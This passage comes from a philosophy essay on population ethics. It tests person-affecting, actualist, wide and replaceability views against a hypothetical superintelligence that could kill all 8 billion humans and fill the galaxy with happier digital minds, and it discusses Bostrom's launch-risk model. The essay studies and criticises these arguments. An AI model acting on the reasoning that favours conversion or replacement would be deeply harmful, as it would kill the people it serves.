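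Narrow views also allow the machine to fill the distant galaxies with barely contented beings instead of ecstatic ones, provided that they would be different individuals, because nobody who exists either way would be worse off. In the paper on the non-identity problem, Thornley argues that narrow views imply at least one of three implausible verdicts in an expanded version of this kind of case. These problems don't refute narrow views by themselves, because every rival has problems too. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the main theories about the value of populations and reports theorems showing that none of them can satisfy all the conditions on certain lists, even though each condition is very plausible.

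### Actualism and the machine's own choice

Actualism looks like a way to protect future humans without counting every being a machine might have made. *The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson 2024) quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine in support of it. Quine wanted a view that lets us limit the population but still requires us to look after the environment for the people who will live in it. He thought we could have both by respecting the interests of the future people who will actually exist.

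But the machine's choice determines who is actual. Suppose we add up the well-being of actual people, counting zero for anyone in an outcome where they don't exist. If the machine is going to choose Preserve, the actual people include the 8 billion and their 10^24 successors in the Milky Way. Their total is higher under Preserve than under Convert, so the machine ought to choose Preserve. If it is going to choose Convert, the actual people include the 8 billion and the 10^45 beings who replace them. Their total is vastly higher under Convert, so the machine ought to choose Convert. Likewise, if it is going to choose Keep, it ought to choose Keep.

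Gustafsson calls this normative variance: what someone ought to do can depend on what they would do. With miserable lives, the pattern is reversed. In a case Gustafsson takes from the philosopher Caspar Hare, someone has to create either Alice or Bob, and either would have a bad life. If they create Alice, only her misery is actual, so they should have created Bob, and vice versa.

Thornley points out that such requirements lack their usual force when someone is still deciding. An undecided machine would learn only that it ought to do whatever it is going to do. For more definite guidance, it would have to predict its own choice, and that prediction would then determine what was right.

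Weak actualism, as Hare calls it, gives a stable answer. It assesses each option by the people who would exist if the machine chose it. Convert and Preserve are each best for their own populations, so both seem permissible. The machine would then be permitted to kill everyone. Gustafsson adds that weak actualism violates some compelling principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

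Gustafsson's own objection to actualism is about successive choices. Suppose you can either stop now or continue. If you stop, only Alice will ever exist. If you continue, Bob will exist too, and you then choose whether to favor him or Alice.

| What you do | Alice's well-being | Bob's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | never exists |
| Continue and favor Bob | 2 | 5 |
| Continue and favor Alice | 4 | 1 |

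If you continued, both of them would be actual, and you would favor Bob, because 2 + 5 is more than 4 + 1. Because you know this in advance, you stop, which leaves Alice as the only actual person, with 3 instead of 2. But she could have had 4 if you had continued and then favored her, so following the theory at every step has made things worse for the only person who counts.

We can put existing humans in Alice's place and digital minds in Bob's. Creating the minds might be good for the humans if the machine then put the humans first. But the machine predicts that once the minds are certain to exist, it will count their interests too, so it doesn't create them. The case seems equally awkward for presentism and necessitarianism, at least if Bob is already alive at the second choice, because his interests then count under those views too.

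### Anna, Lefty and Righty

To apply any of these views, we have to know who is identical to whom. Presentism, for example, counts the person who wakes up in your bed next year only if that person is alive now. We can usually tell, but Thornley thinks person-affecting views face a short argument because they can make our obligations depend on questions about personal identity. Perhaps those questions are empty, meaning that we can stipulate an answer but can't discover one. Our obligations surely can't depend on the answer to an empty question, so person-affecting views would be false. Thornley has some sympathy for this argument but doesn't rely on it, and anyone who believes in deep facts about personal identity can reject it.

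The main argument uses a case adapted from Parfit. Surgeons can split Anna's brain in two and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, share all her psychological features, and her stream of consciousness continues without interruption into both of theirs. If the surgeons don't operate, Anna's life will have a well-being of 80. If they do, she will have 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty will have 100 each after it.

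If both Lefty and Righty are extra people, a hard view requires leaving Anna whole, since 80 is more than 70. Thornley argues that this gets her interests wrong. If only the left half of her brain survived the operation, that would be better for her than not having the operation, because she would be connected to Lefty's wonderful life in every way that could matter. It is hard to see how Righty's survival could turn this gain into a loss. So splitting is better for Anna and very good for everyone else involved, yet the supposedly person-affecting view forbids it. Counting only one of Lefty and Righty as extra would be arbitrary, because the two could be exactly alike.

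A compromise is to give Lefty and Righty half weight each. Thornley tests this with a split in which Anna has 10 before the operation and Lefty and Righty have 60 each afterwards. With half weights the total is 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so Anna should stay whole and have 80. But a different split, with 10 for Anna, 90 for Lefty and 10 for Righty, seems better for Anna than staying whole, because her connection to Lefty alone would make it better. And 60 each is better than 90 and 10, because the total is higher and more equally shared. So the split with 60 each is also better for Anna than staying whole, and half weights give the wrong answer.

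The remaining possibility is that neither Lefty nor Righty is extra. The problems of the total view then return in a new form. If we add up the well-being of everyone who counts, we might have to split people who would have had wonderful lives into enormous numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. We might also have to split somebody to create a happy new person instead of relieving someone else's suffering. And if humans reproduced by splitting, the present generation might have to give up almost everything good in their lives for a less than one-in-a-million chance of a huge population of their own continuations.

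Defenders of narrow views can blame these results on how benefits and harms are added up. Thornley replies that people who hold impersonal views can also change how they add up, so this is no reason to prefer a narrow view. Defenders can also say that these results are less bad than the originals, because the benefits go to continuations of the people who make the sacrifice. That seems to me a real difference in the last example, where Thornley admits to having no further arguments. The point is less persuasive where one person's suffering continues so that somebody else can split.

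### Copies and uploads

A superintelligence might offer to scan the brains of all 8 billion existing people, destroying the brains in the process, and run each scan as a digital mind with a much better life. Whether a narrow view favors this plan depends on whether each upload is the same person as the original, even though the physical events are the same either way. If it is the same person, existing people survive and benefit, so a narrow view favors the plan. If it is a new person with the original's memories, the plan kills all the existing people and benefits none of them, so a narrow view opposes it.

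If uploads count, extra copies of them may also count. Dividing 10^45 beings among 8 billion people gives each person about 10^35 copies. If we count every copy and add up their well-being, a narrow view could require the machine to fill the Milky Way with copies. The view would then require something very close to Convert for the sake of existing people. The machine in Bostrom's example has no use for simulated humans, but a machine serving existing people could start with faithful copies and make them more efficient in small steps. It is unclear at which step they would stop being continuations of anyone.

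One could resist this by holding that Lefty continues Anna's life but an upload would not, because half of Anna's brain goes into Lefty, while no part of a scanned brain need go into an upload. One could also hold that a second happy copy doesn't benefit the original person. Thornley rejects the analogous claim about fission, because how much Lefty's life matters to Anna shouldn't depend on whether Righty exists elsewhere.

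### Gambling with the lives of existing people

A view that counts only existing people does not necessarily protect each of them, even when it is clear who exists. If we combine their gains and losses into a total or an average, a large enough gain for some can outweigh the deaths of others.

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of existing people matter, setting aside future generations and digital minds with moral status. He thinks developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will eventually die if nothing changes.

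The simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of roughly 73. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

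(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40,

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97 percent.

The general version allows for differences in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the annual risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the corresponding quality of life. If the risk of death stays constant at *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*. So we are comparing *q*₀/*m*₀ with (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁, and launching is better if

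*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to almost 99 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, and life were no better, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current level each year, his basic formula gives a best delay of just under nine years, which leaves a 32 percent risk of killing everyone. The 8 billion people alive today could then expect about 774 more years of life each, compared with 700 if the launch were immediate. Waiting fifty years would reduce the risk to less than 4 percent, but the average would fall to about 414 years because roughly seven in ten of those people would die before the launch.

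Anyone who also cares about future generations would find the fifty-year wait much more attractive. Bostrom cites his 2003 work, which showed that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective if they make extinction less likely. The later models in the 2026 paper include discounting, risk aversion and safety tests. Under many settings, the best policy in these models is to move quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

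The averages also don't show conflicts between existing people. An earlier launch is better for those who are old, sick or poor, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while young people with comfortable lives would do better to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off probably makes the best launch date earlier, which moves it further from what is best for the young.

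### The 97 percent deal

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. An online critic of the paper based an objection on this. Suppose the launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give everybody else 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years without a launch. Under the simple model, killing about 7.8 billion people for the benefit of 240 million is therefore better than never launching, and exactly as good as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everybody.

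Most people would find the deal horrifying. The critic adds that if future generations matter even slightly, the deal is better than the gamble, since the survivors could have descendants. So it seems inconsistent to accept the gamble while refusing the deal.

Bostrom replied that the model shows when launching raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He also said it leaves out how benefits are distributed and the possibility that extra years become less valuable as a life gets longer. People who care about equality might object to the deal because its results are so unequal, even if a fair lottery picks the survivors. A narrow view can accommodate this objection, but enough extra years for the survivors would outweigh it unless equality has absolute priority. Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology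 advance, even if the outcomes are equally good. That may well be right, but a right against being sacrificed is a further moral claim that one has to add to a narrow view.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the choice of perspective. He calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that his calculations seem to support. Haggstrom is an existing person who cares about future generations, but the analysis leaves that preference out. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and thinks that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. The comparison with surgery seems weakest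 to me here, because a patient can refuse an operation, while nobody can opt out of a launch that puts everyone at risk.

Bostrom warns in his paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In online discussion, he added that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as the correct one. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament" in which several moral theories have influence, and that studying the components one at a time is useful. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but the 97 percent threshold may not hold once the other components are included. As with the hedonium beings, even a tiny weight for each of the 10^24 possible inhabitants of the Milky Way could add up to more than the 8 billion existing people would gain by living for 1,400 years.

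## Wide views: comparing different people's lives

Narrow views face problems even with much smaller choices than the machine's. In a case from Parfit, a woman named Clare knows that any child she conceives now will have a disease that has no effects until it kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a healthy child who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. But if she doesn't, it is hard to see what complaint her child could have, since a life of forty years can be well worth living and this child would never have existed if Clare had waited.

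This is the non-identity problem. It arises because you would not exist if your parents had not conceived you when they did, which Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, calls the Time-Dependence Claim. The same problem arises in public policy. Suppose a country chooses cheap energy, and the resulting floods and heat waves kill many people centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom, so its victims would never have lived under a cleaner policy, and it is not worse for any of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the person-affecting intuition seems to imply that we can "do no wrong" in such choices.

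One reply is that Clare wrongs her child without making the child worse off, perhaps by violating a right. Parfit answers with the case of Sarah, whose children would have the disease no matter when she conceived them. Most people think it is permissible for Sarah to have a child. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so if only Clare acts wrongly, the explanation must involve the other child Clare could have had. Some philosophers instead accept that Clare does nothing wrong. Parfit discusses one of them, David Boonin, who concedes that this view is harder to accept when a rich society adopts a slightly cheaper energy policy whose waste later kills tens of thousands of people.

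Wide views avoid these results by comparing the life of the child Clare has with the life of the child she could have had instead.

### Parfit's narrow and wide principles

Parfit's principles are about the value of outcomes, except for the Narrow Deontic Principle, which is about acts.

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| Narrow Telic | An outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. |
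| Narrow Deontic | An act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. |
| Weak Narrow | An outcome is in one way worse than another if it would be worse for people. |
| Wide | An outcome is in one way worse than another if it would be less good for people, in that it would benefit people less. |
| Wide Collective | An outcome is in one way better if it would give people a greater total sum of benefits. |
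| Wide Individual | An outcome is in one way better if it would benefit each person more. |

The Wide Principle counts what McMahan calls existential benefits, the good of having a life worth living. If Clare conceives now, her child will live forty years, whereas a different child conceived later would live eighty. Conceiving now is therefore less good for people, even though it isn't worse for anyone.

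The Weak Narrow Principle leaves room for other considerations, but Parfit thinks it still gives absurd results. Suppose Harry will have either one day of pain or two. If he has one, Tom will also exist and suffer for fifty years. If he has two, Dick will exist instead of Tom and suffer for one day. Only Harry exists in both outcomes, and he suffers less in the first, so the principle favors that outcome despite Tom's fifty years of pain.

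The Wide Collective Principle is close to the total view. If each life is a benefit to the person who lives it, the sum of benefits in an outcome is its total well-being. The words "in one way" allow other things to matter, such as equality, but the principle itself ranks Convert far above Preserve, by the same arithmetic as before.

In 1984 Parfit rejected this principle because it seemed to imply what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with splendid lives. He later decided that he should have combined it with the Wide Individual Principle. On the resulting Wide Dual Principle, an outcome can be better in two ways, by giving people more in total and by giving each person more. A hundred billion people at level 1 have a hundred times more well-being in total than a million people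 at level 1,000. But each of the million has a thousand times more, and Parfit thinks the difference per person matters more than the difference in total.

Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, argues that even the best version of the principle cannot avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The difficulty is that if the larger population keeps growing, its advantage in total well-being grows without limit, while the advantage of the million people stays at a factor of a thousand.

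Even a version that avoided the Repugnant Conclusion would do little for existing humans, because hedonium beings are both more numerous and better off. The only complication is that Convert does not benefit *each* person more, since 8 billion people die early. Masny takes Parfit to mean that one outcome is individually better than another if everyone in it has a better life than everyone in the other, and argues that this definition needs revision when outcomes are unequal. If we keep the definition anyway, neither Convert nor Preserve is individually better, so we can compare them only by the total, which favors Convert.

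Some people accept existential benefits but give them less weight than ordinary ones. Parfit calls this a Two-Tier View and argues that it leads to circular rankings of outcomes. The table shows the age each person would reach.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| Second | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| Third | never exists | 60 | 80 |

Moving from the first outcome to the second gives Tom twenty more years, which is an ordinary benefit. It also replaces Dick's eighty years with Harry's sixty, but this loses only existential benefits, which count for less. So the second outcome is better than the first. By the same reasoning, the third is better than the second, and the first is better than the third. Parfit concludes that the three are equally good and that both kinds of benefit have the same weight.

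We could avoid this circle by giving extra weight to people alive at the time of the choice, because they are the same people in every comparison. But with Bostrom's numbers, the extra weight would have to be astronomical.

### Pairing people who are not identical

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, proposes a two-part theory meant to preserve the ordinary explanation of cases like Clare's, which is that the choice is worse for her child.

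The Harm Minimizing View is a rule for choosing between options once we know which person in one option corresponds to which person in another. Each person's highest level is the most well-being they would have under any available option, counting an option in which they don't exist as zero. The harm an option does is the total amount by which the people who exist in it fall short of their highest levels. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm. People who never exist aren't included in this total, so failing to create happy people does no harm.

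The other part pairs people across outcomes. The philosopher David Lewis held that you could have been a plumber if someone sufficiently similar to you, your counterpart, is a plumber in another possible world. Meacham's rule pairs everyone who exists before the choice with themselves. It then pairs as many of the remaining individuals as possible, one to one. If several pairings achieve this, it uses the one that assigns the least harm to the option being assessed.

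Meacham applies this to another of Parfit's cases, a 14-year-old girl who could have a child now or wait until she can look after one properly. Suppose a child born now would have a well-being of 5 and a child born later would have 10. The rule treats the two as counterparts, so having a child now does 5 units of harm, and she ought to wait. The rule also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If we can create either ten people at level 100 or a vast number at level 1, the rule pairs ten members of the vast population with the ten happy people. Each of those ten is 99 units worse off than their counterpart, so creating the vast population does 990 units of harm, while creating the ten happy people does none.

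Meacham acknowledges that someone might call this only a "person-affecting-ish" view. The two children have different parts, different memories and possibly different fathers, so it is a stretch to say that having one is worse for the other.

In Bostrom's example, the pairing works against existing humans. Preserve contains 10^24 beings, nearly all of whom don't exist yet. The rule pairs each of these future beings with a happier one in the hedonium, so Preserve counts as harming them, while Convert harms only the 8 billion existing people. Preserve therefore does less harm only if each existing person would lose more under Convert than about 10^14 times the average difference in well-being between a life in the preserve and a life in the hedonium.

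Suppose the 8 billion would live on in the preserve without having any descendants. There would then be no future humans to pair with hedonium beings, so Preserve would harm nobody and the view would require it. On this view, then, humanity having descendants reverses the case for saving the galaxy, though one might have expected it to strengthen that case.

The view also tends to favor creating nobody. In an online discussion, Meacham considered a choice between creating three people at welfare levels 1, 2 and 3, creating three people at level 2, and creating nobody. Each populated future involves one unit of harm, because somebody in it could have been better off in the other. The empty future involves none, so the view makes it obligatory, even though everybody in the populated futures would have a life worth living. Meacham pointed out that the same thing happens with ordinary identity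 instead of counterparts, so the problem comes from minimizing harm, not from matching people with counterparts.

### Eleven trillion artificial minds

In *Repugnance and replacement*, Michael St Jules compares these views on one case with three possible futures. In A, current and future humans live very long, good lives, and there are no artificial minds. In A+, the same humans are twice as well off, and artificial minds with lives barely worth living serve them. In B, the current humans die early, future humans are never born, and artificial minds flourish. The minds are not uploads of the humans.

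| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion current humans | 1,000 each | 2,000 each | 10 each |
| 1 trillion future humans | 1,000 each | 2,000 each | never exist |
| Artificial minds | none | 10 trillion at 1 each | 11 trillion at 10,000 each |
| Total for everyone | 1.0 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| Total for current humans | 8 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^10 |
| Average | 1,000 | 184 | 9,993 |

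A+ is best for current humans, and B is best in total. To get A, we need a reason to reject A+ that does not also lead to B. St Jules finds one in a two-step rule based on the work of the economist Partha Dasgupta:

1. Drop any outcome that is worse than another with the same people, or, in a wider version, the same number of people.
2. From what remains, choose the outcome that is best for the necessary people.

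A+ and B each contain 11.008 trillion individuals, and B is better, so the same-number version drops A+. A is better than B for the 8 billion current humans, who are the only necessary people. The rule is based on the idea that A+ would be unfair to the minds once they existed, whereas A contains no such minds to treat unfairly.

St Jules reports that the same-people version also selects A, but this seems to be a mistake. A+ contains a trillion future humans who do not exist in B, and B contains a trillion minds who do not exist in A+. Because no two outcomes have the same people, the first step eliminates no outcomes, and the second selects A+.

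A fully wide version changes the second step. It counts the necessary people in full and adds the average well-being of everyone else, multiplied by the smallest number of other people in any outcome, which is one trillion here. A scores about 1.0 × 10^15 and B about 1.0 × 10^16, so this version selects B.

The next table gives the choices under these and other views, both with and without A+ available, with the same-people verdict corrected. Critical-level views subtract their threshold from each person's well-being before adding up the results.

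| View | A, A+ and B available | Only A and B available |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism, necessitarianism | A+ | A |
| Dasgupta, same people | A+ | A |
| Dasgupta, same number | A | A |
| Dasgupta, fully wide | B | B |
| Meacham | B | B |
| Weak actualism | B | A or B |
| Thomas, unbeaten options | B | A or B |
| Thomas, strongest chain | B | A |
| Total view, average view | B | B |
| Critical level below about 10,900 | B | B |

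Applying Meacham's own definitions confirms the verdict for his view. With all three options available, B does about 1.6 × 10^13 units of harm, A does 9.0 × 10^15 and A+ does 1.1 × 10^17. B harms only the current humans, whereas each of the trillion future humans in A has a counterpart who would be 9,000 units better off.

Having A+ as an option makes the philosopher Teruji Thomas's two views, as St Jules describes them, count against favoring current humans. On one view, an option beats another only if it has more total well-being and does less harm, where we measure harm by comparing just those two options. B doesn't beat A, because B harms current humans and A harms nobody. But A+ beats A, and B beats A+, so B is the only option that no other option beats.

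The other view compares two options by how the people who exist in both of them fare. A beats B by 7.9 × 10^12, A+ beats A by 1.0 × 10^15, and B beats A+ by 1.0 × 10^17. To break this cycle, the view compares A's direct win over B with B's indirect win over A, through A+. The indirect win is only as strong as the weaker of its two steps, which is 1.0 × 10^15. That is stronger than A's direct win, so the view ranks B first. On both of Thomas's views, then, the machine may spare the humans if the only way to do so is to leave them as they are, but must replace them if it could also have made them twice as well off with artificial servants.

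Most additive wide views choose B for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on A+. If we pair the trillion future humans in A with a trillion of the minds in B, each pair represents a gain of 9,000, or 9 × 10^15 in total. The current humans lose 990 each, or 7.9 × 10^12 in total. The gains are more than 1,100 times the losses, even if we ignore the other ten trillion minds in B.

St Jules does not find B very counterintuitive. He argues that people today should make some sacrifices for future generations, even if the sacrifices change who will exist, and he sees no reason why it should matter whether those generations are humans or artificial minds. But he thinks B may be too unfair to current humans, and he tentatively prefers something like Dasgupta's rule.

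That rule depends heavily on exact numbers of people. St Jules notes that if B contained one more mind, the first step would no longer drop A+, and the rule would select A+. He suggests fixing this by dropping any option that is worse than another according to every theory in some chosen set, such as the total view and the average view. But B has a higher total and a higher average than A, so the first step would then drop A as well and leave only B. Adding a theory that gives strong priority to the worse off might keep A from being dropped.

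The rule has a further weakness if a superintelligence is choosing. If it can create any number of minds, it could kill the existing humans and create enough euphoric people to match the Milky Way's population under Preserve. That outcome has more well-being than Preserve with the same number of people, so the first step eliminates Preserve. The rule protects the humans in St Jules's case only because the case doesn't include this option.

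### Amy, Bobby and two levers

Suppose we must create either Amy, with a barely good life at level 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life at level 100. As Thornley defines them, narrow views let us choose Amy, while wide views require us to choose Bobby. Thornley argues that neither kind of view can preserve the idea they both start from, that if all else is equal, we may create people with good lives but don't have to.

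The problem for narrow views arises when we add the option of creating both Amy and Bobby at level 10. If we may still create Amy alone at level 1, we may choose something worse for her when the alternative is good for everyone. If we may create both, we may reduce Bobby's well-being from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. If we may create only Bobby, then adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. In St Jules's case, adding A+ makes A wrong in the same way under weak actualism and under Thomas's unbeaten-options view.

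Wide views can require us to create Bobby in all these cases, but Thornley raises a different problem for them. Suppose we first decide whether to create Amy at level 1, and later decide whether to create Bobby at level 100. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, and pulling the right lever prevents Bobby from existing.

If the levers are tied together, we can only pull both, which creates Amy, or neither, which creates Bobby. Wide views then imply that pulling both is wrong. Thornley assumes that tying the levers together makes no difference to what is permissible, so it is also wrong to pull both levers one after the other. This means that once we have pulled the left lever, we must not pull the right one. Thornley also assumes that past choices make no difference to what is permissible, so we must not pull the right lever even if we never pulled the left one. But leaving the right lever alone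 means creating Bobby. We are therefore required to create a happy person, which contradicts the idea we started with.

A defender of wide views has to reject one of the two assumptions. Thornley credits Olle Risberg with a reason to reject the assumption about the levers, which is that tying them together removes the options of creating both people and of creating neither. Thornley replies with a case involving four buttons, which create only Amy, only Bobby, both or neither. If the extra options make it permissible to create only Amy, then it is permissible to press the button for Amy even when the button for Bobby is right beside it, which few people attracted to wide views would want to say.

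Saying that past choices matter seems more promising. Many philosophers think a person should make a plan and stick to it, even if some of its steps would not be required on their own. On such a view, it is wrong to create Amy while planning to pass up Bobby, but someone who learns about Bobby only later has done nothing wrong. Thornley objects that if a friend asked us whether to have a child, we would then need to know about their earlier reproductive decisions. If the friend once knowingly passed up a happier child, it might now be wrong to have this one, however wonderful its life would be. And if the friend must create Bobby because they previously created Amy, it is unclear for whose sake, since Amy already exists and gains nothing. If it is for Bobby's sake, the same reason would apply had Amy never existed.

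Defenders could accept this as a drawback. Or they could avoid the contradiction by giving up neutrality and agreeing with Parfit's Wide Principle that creating Bobby is better no matter what happened with Amy.

If Thornley is right, we should give up wide views, but this would make little difference to the humans in Bostrom's example, because wide views mostly don't protect them. The same matter cannot support both human descendants and hedonium at the same time, so in the Milky Way the two choices are tied together, like the levers. Wide views therefore imply that it is wrong to create the worse-off beings there instead of the better-off ones, at least if existing people's interests don't tip the balance.

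### Priority for the worse off

St Jules suggests that someone with a wide view could still choose A by giving priority to the worse off, since a benefit might matter more when it goes to somebody with less. Under B, the current humans end up at level 10, while the beings who gain would have had 1,000 anyway.

To estimate how much more it would have to matter, suppose one more unit of well-being has a weight of 1/*x*^*p* for someone at level *x*, so that a larger *p* gives stronger priority to the worse off. The table compares A with B, pairing the trillion future humans with a trillion of the minds and leaving out the other ten trillion.

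| *p* | A unit at level 10 counts as much as this many at level 1,000 | Weighted gains from B divided by weighted losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,136 |
| 1 | 100 | 62 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 0.012 |

Priority weighting favors the humans once *p* is slightly above 2. That is a strong priority, but people who care a great deal about the worst off might accept it. If we keep the same levels but replace the trillion future humans with Bostrom's 10^24, *p* has to exceed 8, so a unit at level 10 has to count more than 10^16 times as much as a unit at level 1,000.

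Such strong priority applies to anyone who is badly off, not just to people alive today. If about 8 billion of the 10^24 beings in the preserve had lives as bad as the ones Convert cuts short, as many people would be that badly off under Preserve as under Convert. Those 8 billion, like the miserable lives considered earlier, would be a tiny share of the preserve's population.

Giving priority to the largest individual losses doesn't help either. Each current human loses 990 if the machine chooses B instead of A. But if it chooses A, each future human falls 9,000 short of their counterpart in B, so on a wide view choosing A causes the largest losses. We could reply that only the current humans lose anything in the ordinary sense, but that reply relies on a narrow view again.

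Parfit leaves room for a different kind of priority for existing people, one that affects what we ought to do but not which outcome is better. Suppose Jack is seventy and about to die. We can either give him one more year or ensure that Jane, who would live to eighty, exists instead of Sally, who would live to sixty. Parfit thinks the outcome with Jane is better. But he finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack anyway, just as we ought to save our own children even when we could save more of strangers' children.

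On this view, the hedonium could make Convert the better outcome while the machine ought to put existing people first. Parfit warns that if each generation favors itself in this way, the quality of life may keep falling until people have wrecked the Earth. His example involves only twenty years of one possible life, and he doesn't say how large the greater benefits could become before they outweigh what we owe to Jack. The comparison with parents raises another difficulty. Parents have a special relationship with their children, but it is not obvious that a machine would have one with the people alive when it chooses.

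## Killing people and replacing them

On the views covered so far, the deaths of 8 billion people count against Convert only as a loss of well-being, which other gains might outweigh. Many would object more simply that the machine would be killing people. Whether a good replacement can make up for a killing is an old question in the ethics of eating meat.

### From pigs to people

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating pork by claiming that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since farmers wouldn't breed pigs if nobody ate bacon. The philosopher Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. It holds that if a farmer kills an animal and replaces it with another whose life is as pleasant as the rest of the first animal's would have been, the gain makes up for the loss.

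Utilitarians who hold the total view have to accept this, at least in principle. Singer contrasts them with utilitarians who hold the prior existence view, which is another name for necessitarianism. On the total view, he writes, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles for something valuable, and breaking one didn't matter as long as the contents could be moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure can't exist apart from a conscious being.

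Singer also points out that the argument justifies much more than farming. If it is good to create happy life, it is presumably good to have as many happy beings as the planet can hold. That would imply that we should eliminate almost all humans to make room for far larger numbers of small, happy animals. Convert is the same case with digital minds instead of animals and a galaxy instead of a planet.

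In *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, Delon describes two ways a farm animal's good life might offset its early death. The animal might be better off with a short, happy life than with none, or the world might be better even if the animal isn't. Only the claim about the world carries over to Convert, because the people alive now don't owe their lives to a machine's plan to replace them, as a pig may owe its life to the farmer's plan to kill it.

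Some utilitarians try to separate the killing from the replacement. *Against Animal Replaceability* proposes that a new animal's life can compensate for a killing only if it is a consequence of that killing, and that the result of a sequence of actions is not a consequence of any single action in it. If a farmer kills one animal and then breeds another, the new life therefore doesn't compensate for the killing. This proposal might not rule out killing by the machine, which could take a body apart and build hedonium from its atoms in one continuous action. It would be strange if the machine were allowed to kill everybody just because it didn't pause between the two steps.

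Singer's own solution in the chapter appeals to self-awareness. A being that sees itself as existing over time can want to go on living, and killing it thwarts that preference. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a utilitarian who lets some people's preferences outweigh a desire to live should also let newly created preferences outweigh it. Singer replied that satisfying a preference somebody already has is good, but creating a preference in order to satisfy it may not be. We have reason to give thirsty people water, but not to make people thirsty so that we can give it to them. He suggests thinking of each new preference as a debit in a moral ledger that satisfying the preference merely cancels.

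At first this seems to rule out Convert, because satisfying the hedonium beings' preferences can't make up for 8 billion thwarted desires to live. But even very happy people don't get everything they want, so their lives leave small debits too. Let *D* be the debit from killing an existing person and *d* the average debit that a life in the preserve leaves. If the hedonium beings want nothing they lack, Convert leaves the smaller total debit when

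10^24 × *d* > 8 × 10^9 × *D*,

which holds if *d* is more than 8 × 10^-15 of *D*. One disappointed wish per lifetime would probably be enough.

Singer recognizes that the debit view seems to imply that it would have been better if none of us had been born. He responds by adding a value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so that a universe full of people with rich lives is better than a universe without sentient life. This brings impersonal value back, and he admits that it isn't easy to see what to do when the two kinds of value clash. In a comment on the chapter, Leslie Francis adds that greater credits elsewhere could still outweigh a debit unless debits have something like absolute weight.

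Delon reports that Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian. On that view persons are also replaceable, but they are harder to replace because their lives are rich and killing them has many side effects. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, thought the main reason against murder was the terror it causes in other people, but a superintelligence would cause no such terror if it killed everyone at once and without warning.

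### Suboptimal Earth and Suboptimal Paradise

Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, discusses the Replacement Argument, which is supposed to show that a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, notes that academics have barely mentioned this argument since, although they keep repeating a similar one against negative utilitarianism, which tells us only to minimize suffering and so seems to recommend painlessly killing everyone. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering, is at least as vulnerable to such objections, and two of his cases involve replacement.

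- **Suboptimal Earth:** Someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. The future total of well-being would then be greater, possibly only slightly.
- **Suboptimal Paradise:** The world has become a paradise without suffering. Someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have more well-being in total, possibly only slightly more.

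Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases. Convert is a version of Suboptimal Earth with an enormous gain. Suboptimal Paradise tests the theory more cleanly, because nobody can defend the killing as a way to end misery and the gain may be tiny.

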